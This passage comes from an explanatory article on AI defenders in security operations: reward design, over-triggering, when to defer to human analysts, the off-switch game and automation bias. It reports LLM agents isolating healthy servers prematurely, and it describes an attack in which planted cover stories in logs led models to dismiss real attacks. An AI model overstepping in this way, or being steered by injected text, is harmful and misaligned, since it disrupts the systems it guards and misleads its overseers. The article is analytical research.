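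Raising the penalty for closing an alert about a real attack to five points should have made the model close alerts only when the probability of an attack was below about 15%, rather than 40%. In two runs with the higher penalty, the model wrongly closed 43% and 70% of unfamiliar attacks, compared with 57% and 68% under the original penalty. Canale attributes this disappointing result partly to the training method, GRPO, which has the model answer each alert several times and scores each answer by how far its reward is from the group's average, relative to the spread within the group.

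Suppose half the answers to an attack alert close it and half send it to review. After this adjustment, closing scores equally far below the average whether the penalty was one point or five. On a harmless alert, closing scores just as far above the average. If the model only ever chose between these two answers, and only the verdict affected its reward, training would favour closing any alert that was more likely harmless than not, whatever penalty the designer had set.

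OpenSec's training run may have had a similar problem. Barnes used a method that rescales each part of the reward separately before adding them. Unless the parts were weighted again afterwards, the penalty of 0.1 per step could have counted for as much as the points for containment. Training may therefore teach a different threshold from the one calculated from the reward as designed.

### Habits from pretraining

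OpenSec's reward cannot explain why GPT-5.2 and the other models in its comparison over-triggered, since none of them had trained on it. They may have learned this behavior in pretraining, the first stage of training, when a language model learns to predict vast amounts of text. That text presumably includes many incident response guides in which a defender isolates machines and blocks domains.

Some of the models' behaviour fits the idea that they act because a situation resembles incidents they have read about. All eight began their investigations with almost the same sequence of searches, alerts and emails, regardless of the scenario, and GPT-5.2 kept containing the same kinds of harmless target. While developing OpenSec, Barnes also found that models were less willing to contain anything when the simulated evidence lacked realistic details about where it came from. This fits too, because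 a less realistic incident would bear less resemblance to the ones they have read about.

Premature action could also come from the training that follows pretraining, when companies teach their models to follow instructions and complete tasks. They often use reinforcement learning with rewards that they don't publish. If those rewards give points for finishing a task and none for correctly leaving something alone, they would encourage intervention. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took containment action in 62.5% of episodes, and its successor, Sonnet 4.6, did so in all of them. Successive models from one company probably learn from similar text, so the difference is mild evidence that later training affects this behaviour, unless the test settings caused it.

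A fair test would give the same incidents to one model after pretraining and again after each later training stage. OpenSec compares only finished models, and even the "untrained" Qwen3 had already been trained to follow instructions. Both explanations may well be right, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce actions the model tries. If a model already contains something in 97.5% of episodes before reinforcement learning, there will be almost no episodes in which it holds off and is scored for doing so.

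### Changing the reward

A designer could give points for gathering evidence before acting. In the hobby project, the developer added 1.5 points for containing a target that an earlier investigation had confirmed as compromised. The trained model scored 5.48 on a type of attack it had not seen in training, compared with 4.91 for the same model without training. This is weak evidence that the bonus helped, because the developer also changed several other parts of the training and didn't report how often the final model isolated healthy servers. The trained model scored well below a simple hand-written policy on one of the three attack types it had seen in training.

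Such a bonus must depend on what the investigation finds. If any search about a target earns it, the agent can run one and ignore the result. Featherless lists "gating" among the behaviors rewarded in its run, which presumably means checking evidence before containment, but the model did not do this significantly more often after training. Even a well-designed bonus can encourage too much investigation. An agent that is penalized in proportion to the harm its mistakes cause already has a reason to run the log query when the chance of compromise is between 1.3% and 40%. The bonus would make it delay on servers that it should isolate at once.

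Penalising missed attacks would remedy inaction, such as the 15 episodes in which Sonnet 4.5 investigated and then contained nothing. But it would make over-triggering worse. A one-point penalty for each miss, on top of the one-point reward the defender already forgoes, would lower OpenSec's threshold for acting from one third to one fifth. Penalties for rare disasters are also hard to learn from, because a defender has fewer disasters as it improves and so gets less guidance. Bates and colleagues give this as a reason their disaster penalty produced poor results.

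Barnes proposes starting with supervised training on successful responses, then moving to reinforcement learning and penalizing misses only after the model has learned to choose the right targets. The supervised stage would give the model examples of restraint that it might never produce itself. The triage study supports that stage but shows that reinforcement learning can undo its benefits, so developers would need to test the model on unfamiliar attacks after each stage. A flawed early reward may also teach habits that are hard to remove.

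The most direct remedy is to set the training penalties in proportion to the harm that errors would do in deployment. If a correct isolation of the payments server earns one point, a false one should lose a ninth of a point, because a miss does nine times as much harm as a false isolation. OpenSec's penalty is larger, at half a point, so the right penalty for this server would make the agent act more readily. An interceptor that should fire only when it is 99% sure of its target needs a penalty of 99 points for each point it can earn. Neither penalty should be capped, because the harm keeps growing as more servers are isolated. Hammar and Stadler trained network defenders on a reward that penalized both kinds of error, and the defenders learned to wait for evidence before blocking access.

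Accurate costs may still give the defender too little guidance during training, if it learns the outcome only at the end of a long episode. Designers often add intermediate points for apparent progress, and the defender may then collect those points instead of doing its job. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* how to add such points without changing which policy is best. The designer assigns each state of the task a value, called its potential, and adds to the reward at each step

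γ × (potential of the new state) − (potential of the old state)

where γ is the rate at which the training discounts later rewards. Suppose γ is 1 and the potential rises by 0.3 when the agent has examined a suspected server. The agent gains 0.3 points for examining it, but loses them when the case ends and the potential returns to zero. Over a whole episode, every course of action receives the same total, so needless investigation brings no profit. The early points merely help the agent discover that investigating leads somewhere useful.

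This method, potential-based shaping, preserves good policies, but it also preserves mistakes in the underlying reward. If it were added to OpenSec's reward, the threshold of one third would remain, and so would the incentive to contain everything once the cap is reached. It also has no effect on training that compares only the total rewards of episodes with the same starting point, because it adds the same number of points to each episode. Bates and colleagues consider it an open question whether anyone can define a suitable potential when the defender sees only part of the network.

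Even if the reward penalizes every error correctly, an agent learns the wrong policy when attacks are much more common in training than in deployment, as they would be for a defender trained in OpenSec. Suppose half the payments servers in training are compromised, and the reward favors isolating a server when its chance of compromise is above one third. A flagged server in training then has a 95% chance of being compromised, so the agent learns to isolate every flagged server. On the company's real network, a server with the same alert has only a 15.4% chance of being compromised, so the agent should hold or investigate.

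Training with realistic base rates would avoid rewarding premature isolation, but the agent would see very few attacks. The designer can instead keep an even mix of attacked and healthy servers and count each false isolation 99 times as heavily, to make up for the missing healthy servers. A method such as GRPO may cancel that extra weight, because it normalizes rewards within each group. Showing the agent more healthy servers would still work, because normalization doesn't change how often each kind of case appears.

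## When to hand the decision to a human

A defender that has investigated and is still unsure can pass the case to a person, who may know things that aren't in the logs. But the person's time costs money, an attacker can use the delay, and people make mistakes too.

Suppose the log query on the payments server has found traces of an intruder, which raises the chance of compromise to 62%. An analyst could review the case before the defender isolates the server. The review costs $500 of the analyst's time, and the analyst is wrong 5% of the time, whether the server is compromised or healthy. If there is an attacker, the delay adds $30,000 of harm. The expected cost of asking is

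$500 + 0.379 × 0.05 × $20,000 + 0.621 × (0.95 × $30,000 + 0.05 × $180,000) ≈ $24,200

Isolating the server at once costs $7,600, less than asking an analyst first, so the defender should not ask. Almost three quarters of the cost of asking is harm done during the delay. If intruders take 29 minutes on average to break out, as in the earlier calculations, $30,000 corresponds to a delay of just over five minutes. Asking first would be worthwhile only if the analyst answered within about 18 seconds.

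The answer changes if the defender is about to wipe the server, which can't be undone and costs $200,000 if the server was healthy. With the other figures unchanged, the expected cost is $75,900 for wiping at once and $27,600 for asking an analyst first. Waiting is still worthwhile if the analyst needs 28 minutes.

| Action | Hold | Ask an analyst first | Act at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the server | Below 1.0% | 1.0% to 33% | Above 33% |
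| Wipe the server | Below 6.9% | 6.9% to 83% | Above 83% |

These ranges assume no cheaper check is available. When the chance of compromise was still 15.4%, asking an analyst would have cost $7,100, compared with $5,800 for the log query.

The defender can also isolate the server immediately and then ask the analyst whether to wipe it or reconnect it. If five minutes offline costs $2,500 in lost payments, the expected cost falls from $27,600 to about $10,800, because an intruder can't do more harm while the analyst decides. Even if nobody is considering a wipe, isolating first and asking afterwards costs slightly less than isolating the server without review ($7,400 against $7,600).

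### Learning when to defer

In 1970 C. K. Chow studied classifiers that can reject a case instead of deciding it, for a fixed penalty. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c for a rejection, the classifier should answer only when it is at least 1 − c confident. For example, if the penalty for a rejection is a tenth of the penalty for an error, it should answer only when it is at least 90% confident.

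Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) applied similar reasoning to software assistants. Its example is a program that reads a user's email and can schedule a meeting, ask whether the user wants one, or do nothing. The harms and benefits of each option set two thresholds on the probability that the user wants the meeting, and asking is the best choice when the probability falls between them. The table for the payments server has the same structure.

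A fixed penalty for asking a human ignores that people are better at some cases than others. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) compares the classifier and the expert on each case. If all errors are equally bad and asking has no other downside, the classifier should defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right. A model that is 90% confident should then defer to an analyst who gets 95% of such cases right, but a model that is 60% confident should keep a case that the analyst would get right only 55% of the time. So the model's confidence alone isn't enough to determine when it should escalate.

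Mozannar and Sontag train the model by adding "defer" to its list of possible answers. Each training case includes the correct answer and the expert's answer. Training always pushes the model towards the correct answer, and also towards deferring if the expert was right. They prove that a sufficiently flexible model that minimises this training loss follows the best deferral rule. A simpler model also benefits, because it can concentrate on cases that people get wrong instead of learning every kind of case moderately well.

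This method requires a record of both what experts decided and what was happening in each case. A SOC has plenty of analysts' verdicts, but it may never learn whether the alerts they closed were real threats. Later research, including *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), covers choosing among several experts, which would suit a SOC whose three tiers of staff differ in skill and cost.

### The off-switch game

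*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan et al., 2016) analyses when a machine built to serve a person should let that person stop it. The machine can take an action directly, propose it and wait for the person to respond, or switch itself off. It is uncertain how good or bad the action would be for the person. If the person always chooses correctly, proposing the action is never worse than the alternatives, because the person will allow it only if it is good. Proposing is strictly better if the machine assigns some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad.

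The advantage of asking is the smaller of the action's expected gain when it is good and its expected loss when it is bad. For the payments server, with a 62% chance of compromise, these are $111,700 and $7,600. Consulting an infallible analyst would therefore save $7,600, the expected loss from isolating the server when it isn't compromised. But this game assumes that waiting does no harm. If waiting adds $30,000 of harm whenever the server is compromised, the expected harm is $18,600, which exceeds the $7,600 saved, so even an infallible analyst isn't worth consulting first.

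Human error weakens the case for deferring too. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. They show that deferring is most valuable when the machine is very uncertain and the person rarely errs. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) finds that a machine has less reason to accept being switched off if it is too certain of what the person wants and knows that the person is irrational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a machine dealing with an imperfectly rational person will leave its off switch working only if the machine is uncertain.

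Overconfidence is dangerous in a defender that decides for itself when to ask for human review. If it puts the chance of compromise at 99% when the true figure is 20%, it will calculate that a review is nearly worthless. A company can reduce this danger by recalibrating the defender's probabilities, or by requiring review of certain actions however confident the defender is.

In the off-switch game, the person can stop an action only before it happens. When a defender isolates a server, staff can also reverse the action afterwards, as they can with Microsoft's automatic containment. A company can therefore let a defender isolate servers without asking and still make sure that the defender can't stop staff from reconnecting them.

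### Signs that a case needs a person

Most organisations don't calculate the expected cost of every handover. They use simpler triggers, each of which misses some cases.

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | Close calls that the model recognises as close | Confident mistakes |
| Irreversible action | Wipes, deletions, interceptor launches | Many small isolations that add up to an outage |
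| Important asset | Very expensive outages | Intrusions that begin on ordinary machines |
| Missing evidence | Empty searches and silent logs | Planted evidence that looks complete |
| Contradictory proposals | Cases where repeated answers disagree | Mistakes the model makes every time |

When one kind of error is worse than the other, the hardest decisions are near the action threshold rather than near a probability of 50%. Chowdhury and Tanvir set their escalation threshold at 9.1%, then added a safety rule for low-confidence alerts, which escalates any with a probability between 45% and 55%. The rule never changes a decision because those alerts are already above the threshold.

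Whether an important server should be isolated immediately or referred to an analyst depends on why it is important. If an outage during a sale raises the cost of a false isolation to $100,000, isolating the server at 62% costs $37,900 and asking first costs $25,700, so an analyst should decide. If the server is important because a breach would do ten times as much harm, including during the delay, isolating it still costs $7,600, while asking first costs about $234,000. A rule that sends every decision about "critical" servers to a person would therefore delay the response in the cases where delay does the most damage.

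It may also leave the early stages of an attack unreviewed. *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), by MalwareTech, the security researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware, explains that ransomware gangs typically start with one employee's computer or account. They then look for stored credentials of more powerful accounts, such as those IT staff use to provide support.

Missing evidence is a good trigger for handing the decision to a human if that person can supply the evidence, but an analyst can't recover a log that an intruder has erased. AIDA's stricter standard for dismissal relies partly on this trigger.

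### Acting only when proposals agree

Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, developed a trigger based on contradictory proposals. A language model suggests several ways to respond to an incident and predicts how long recovery would take after each one. The system measures how well these predictions agree:

consistency = exp(−0.9 × variance of the predicted times)

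The consistency is 1 if all the predictions are equal and approaches 0 as they diverge. If it is above a threshold, the system chooses the action with the shortest predicted recovery. Otherwise, the system delays acting and gets feedback from an expert or a test on a replica of the network, then uses the model to generate new proposals.

In one example from Hammar and colleagues, the model proposes isolating a database server, blocking an internet address or updating the firewall, and predicts recovery times of 10, 12 and 11. They describe these times as similar, but the consistency score is 0.55, below the 0.9 threshold in their experiments. With three whole-number predictions, the score exceeds 0.9 only if all three are identical.

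The threshold was set using 100 sets of proposals in which the system would have picked a "hallucinated" action, meaning one that doesn't bring recovery closer, so that at most 5% of such actions would pass. The share of hallucinated actions among those actually taken can be higher than 5%. If four fifths of the system's choices were hallucinated, and 5% of those passed along with a fifth of the useful ones, half of the actions taken would be hallucinated. The 5% limit also assumes that future incidents resemble the ones used to set the threshold, and an attacker can make them differ.

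On 25 recorded incidents, the system needed an average of 12 actions to recover, compared with 16 for the best of three leading models from 2025. Removing the consistency check raised the share of hallucinated actions from 2% to 6%. The system asked for feedback 2.24 times on average, and 1.13 of those requests were unnecessary. An extra test on a replica may cause little harm, but if each delay causes $30,000 of harm, unnecessary questions to an analyst could easily cost more than the mistakes they prevent.

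The test also compares proposals only by their predicted recovery times, so a model counts as consistent if it predicts the same time for isolating the wrong server as for blocking the right address.

### What analysts do with an AI's verdict

The calculation for the payments server assumed that the analyst's mistakes don't depend on the defender's output. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested this with 167 professional analysts. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent in the trial.

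Each analyst judged 25 real emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. A control group of 52 worked without the agent. Another 56 saw its verdicts and explanations, with the emails it classified as malicious first in the queue. The remaining 59 saw the emails in the same order but didn't know about the agent. Because the agent had classified every email in the collection correctly, Bono gave some emails false verdicts with plausible explanations.

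When the agent wrongly labeled an attack "not malicious", analysts who saw the verdict missed the attack 46% of the time, compared with 17% in the control group. Analysts accepted 54% of false "malicious" verdicts, which was not significantly different from the 48% of the same kind of email that the control group wrongly judged malicious. False "not malicious" verdicts therefore seem more likely to mislead analysts than false "malicious" ones. Each analyst saw only one false verdict of each kind, so the effect sizes are uncertain.

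Bono concludes that analysts should not review emails the agent calls harmless, because they would mostly agree with it anyway. The Microsoft product works this way. But when the agent wrongly called attacks harmless, analysts who saw its verdict still caught 54% of them. If nobody reviews these emails, the company misses all of those attacks.

Whether a review is worthwhile depends on the costs of the two errors. Bono told the analysts that 5% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were wrong. At that rate, the trial's results imply the following for 1,000 such verdicts:

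| Review | Attacks caught, out of 50 | False alarms, out of 950 harmless emails |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Analyst sees the verdict | 27 | 130 |
| Analyst doesn't see the verdict | 41 | 330 |

Having analysts review emails with the verdict visible is better than no review only if missing an attack is at least five times as bad as a false alarm, not counting about 14 hours of the analysts' time. Hiding the verdict is better than showing it only if a miss is more than about 14 times as bad. Bono's scoring gave analysts four points for recognising an attack and one for recognising a harmless email. Bono's conclusion is right at that four-to-one ratio, but at the payments server's ratio of nine to one, analysts should review the emails with the verdicts visible, unless their time costs too much.

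Even a company that skips these reviews should have analysts check a random sample without seeing the agent's verdicts. Otherwise the company can't reliably notice when the agent starts missing more attacks.

### Deciding in advance what a model may close

In Canale's simulation, language models that could close alerts freely removed about 90% of false positives. However, Gemini 4 also closed every alert for 12 of the 39 detected attacks, and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so for 17.

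An attacker could make this worse by writing an innocent explanation into a program's name, a command or the stated reason for an access request. Direct instructions to call an alert harmless rarely worked. Cover stories worked better, such as a claim that engineers had authorised a debugger for an urgent repair. Canale had another language model write these stories, see the verdict and try again. Among cases that Flash-Lite had not already closed, it closed 22% after one attempt and 56% within eight. Gemini 4 closed 17% after one attempt and still 17% within four. The models were told to treat log text as untrusted data, but that instruction doesn't help when the data are false.

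Canale's fixed policy, applied before the model receives an alert, limits which alerts the model may close. The policy relies partly on a risk score for each user, machine or program. The score rises with each suspicious signal and halves every six hours. Alerts with a score of at least 0.9 go straight to analysts.

On the first three simulated networks, this system found 61% of all attacks with 5.8 false positives a day, compared with 17.8 a day without the model. On three new networks, created after Canale fixed the configuration, it found 57% with the same number of false positives a day. Across all six networks, Gemini 4 missed 4 of the 48 attacks that depended on its decision, or about 8%, all of them on the new networks. An attacker who wrote cover stories for seven more attacks hid none of them, because each had another alert that the attacker couldn't influence.

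Part of the improvement came from better detection software, which on one simulated network raised the share of attacks still flagged after Gemini 4's review from 37% to 67%. Sending more alerts to analysts also can't help with attacks that never raise an alert. The whole system detected only 17% of attacks of types that Canale had not used to tune the rules, compared with 88% of attacks of familiar types.

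The best amount of review also depends on how accurate analysts are. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* simulated this in September 2026 with illustrative figures, assuming that analysts recognise 90% of attacks and wrongly confirm 5% of false alarms. Raising the share of alerts they review from 12% to 100% reduced the false-alarm rate from 12.6% to 0.7%, but also reduced detection from 97.1% to 88.5%, because analysts rejected some real attacks.

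In the paper's model, both error rates change linearly with the share of alerts reviewed, so once the harm from each kind of error is fixed, the best choice is to review either as many alerts as possible or none. The paper instead concludes that the best amount lies between the extremes. With these figures, and leaving out analysts' time, full review is best unless a miss does more than about 68 times as much harm as a false alarm. The simulation also assumes that automatic responses always work and that analysts cause no delay. A SOC therefore can't use its figures to decide how many analysts to employ, but they show that human review can lower detection.

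### A veto exercised in seconds

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence units shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed its crew of two. On 2 April another unit shot down an American F/A-18 and killed the pilot. In both cases the Patriot system had misclassified the aircraft as a missile.

People could have stopped the launch against the Tornado. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry (2004), the launch crew had about one minute to decide. Their screen showed a missile heading towards them, and the aircraft did not answer the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft. The crew had learned to react quickly and trust the system, and their training had not concentrated on recognising false alarms. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the system would probably have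 reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

The crew's authority to refuse was therefore a weak safeguard. The system had already used almost all the evidence they had, and they had no time to get more. In the payments-server calculation, a person who accepts whatever the system reports has an error rate close to 100% in the cases where the system is wrong, so asking that person adds delay without improving the decision.

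The US Defense Science Board's task force on the Patriot (2005) described the system as largely automatic in operation and recommended giving operators more involvement and control. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, while Patriot units engaged only nine ballistic missiles. With so many friendly aircraft for each enemy missile, even a very low rate of misclassification was dangerous. Operators with a minute to decide needed to know that base rate beforehand.

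A veto with a short time limit can still be useful if the person has independent evidence. Petrov also had only minutes in 1983, but he knew the faults of his warning system and had reason to expect a real attack to look different. A company that wants its analysts to provide oversight should test them with false recommendations, as Bono did, and measure how many they reject in the time they would have in a real incident.

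### Is human approval too slow?

Several security executives argue that companies can no longer wait for human approval. In CRN's *Automating More Security Decisions Key To Keeping Up With AI Attacks*, Dov Yoran of Command Zero says that human responders can't keep up with automated attacks. Paul Nguyen of Permiso adds that security staff hesitate because they fear losing their jobs if they wrongly shut down an executive's email. In *Autonomous AI Defense* (2026), Curt Aubley of Sevii argues for letting AI act more freely. All three lead companies that sell security products, so they benefit if customers accept this argument. But the payments-server calculation supports part of it, because at 62%, an analyst who takes five minutes to approve an isolation is too slow.

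MalwareTech replies that self-spreading attacks are decades old and that breakout times were already falling before ChatGPT appeared. MalwareTech argues that most of the damaging delay comes after an analyst has recognised the attack, while other departments discuss what to do. If the discussion takes 30 minutes and the intruder breaks out in 29, even instant AI triage won't help. MalwareTech recommends making networks harder to move through, for instance by limiting where powerful accounts can log in.

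This is a good argument against buying faster triage alone. It also supports automatic containment, since waiting for approval is part of the delay that MalwareTech describes. A company could remove much of that delay without AI by deciding in advance which servers an analyst or a program may isolate, and on what evidence. People would still make the decision, but before the attack, when they had time to consider the consequences.

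Others would divide the work between software and people. SecureWorld's *Alert Fatigue Was the Old Problem. Decision Latency Is the New One* recommends removing people only from the steps where speed is decisive. SecurityWeek accepts automatic containment in the first seconds but recommends handing over to people when confidence drops or the stakes get too high. Gonen Fink of Palo Alto Networks, another vendor, told CRN that software could handle known threats completely and leave new ones to people.

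Practitioners have reasons for caution. In a 2026 survey of 536 IT and security professionals by the training organisation SANS, 63% reported significant shortcomings in AI threat detection or response, and two thirds said AI had misdirected them at least once in the past year (Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks*). In the same article, SANS instructor Matt Bromiley describes an intruder who went from exploring a network to spreading through it within minutes. Defenders usually have time to catch up at that stage.

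Canale compared automatic action with human review in simulation. The system that acted on the model's verdicts contained 17 attacks, in a median of 8.9 minutes, and sent six cases a day to people. Two of its 16 daily actions affected something harmless. When a person reviewed every alert, the defence contained 32 attacks, but the median time rose to 28.7 minutes and people had to do 76 reviews a day.

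Suppose each attack could cause $180,000 of avoidable harm, intruders broke out after 29 minutes on average, and every containment took the median time. The automatic system would then prevent about $2.3 million of harm and the human reviewers about $2.1 million, before counting false containments and analysts' time. The automatic system's speed roughly makes up for the attacks it misses. Combining the two could therefore prevent more harm than either alone, if the system contained the clearest cases at once and people reviewed the rest, though this would save analysts little time.
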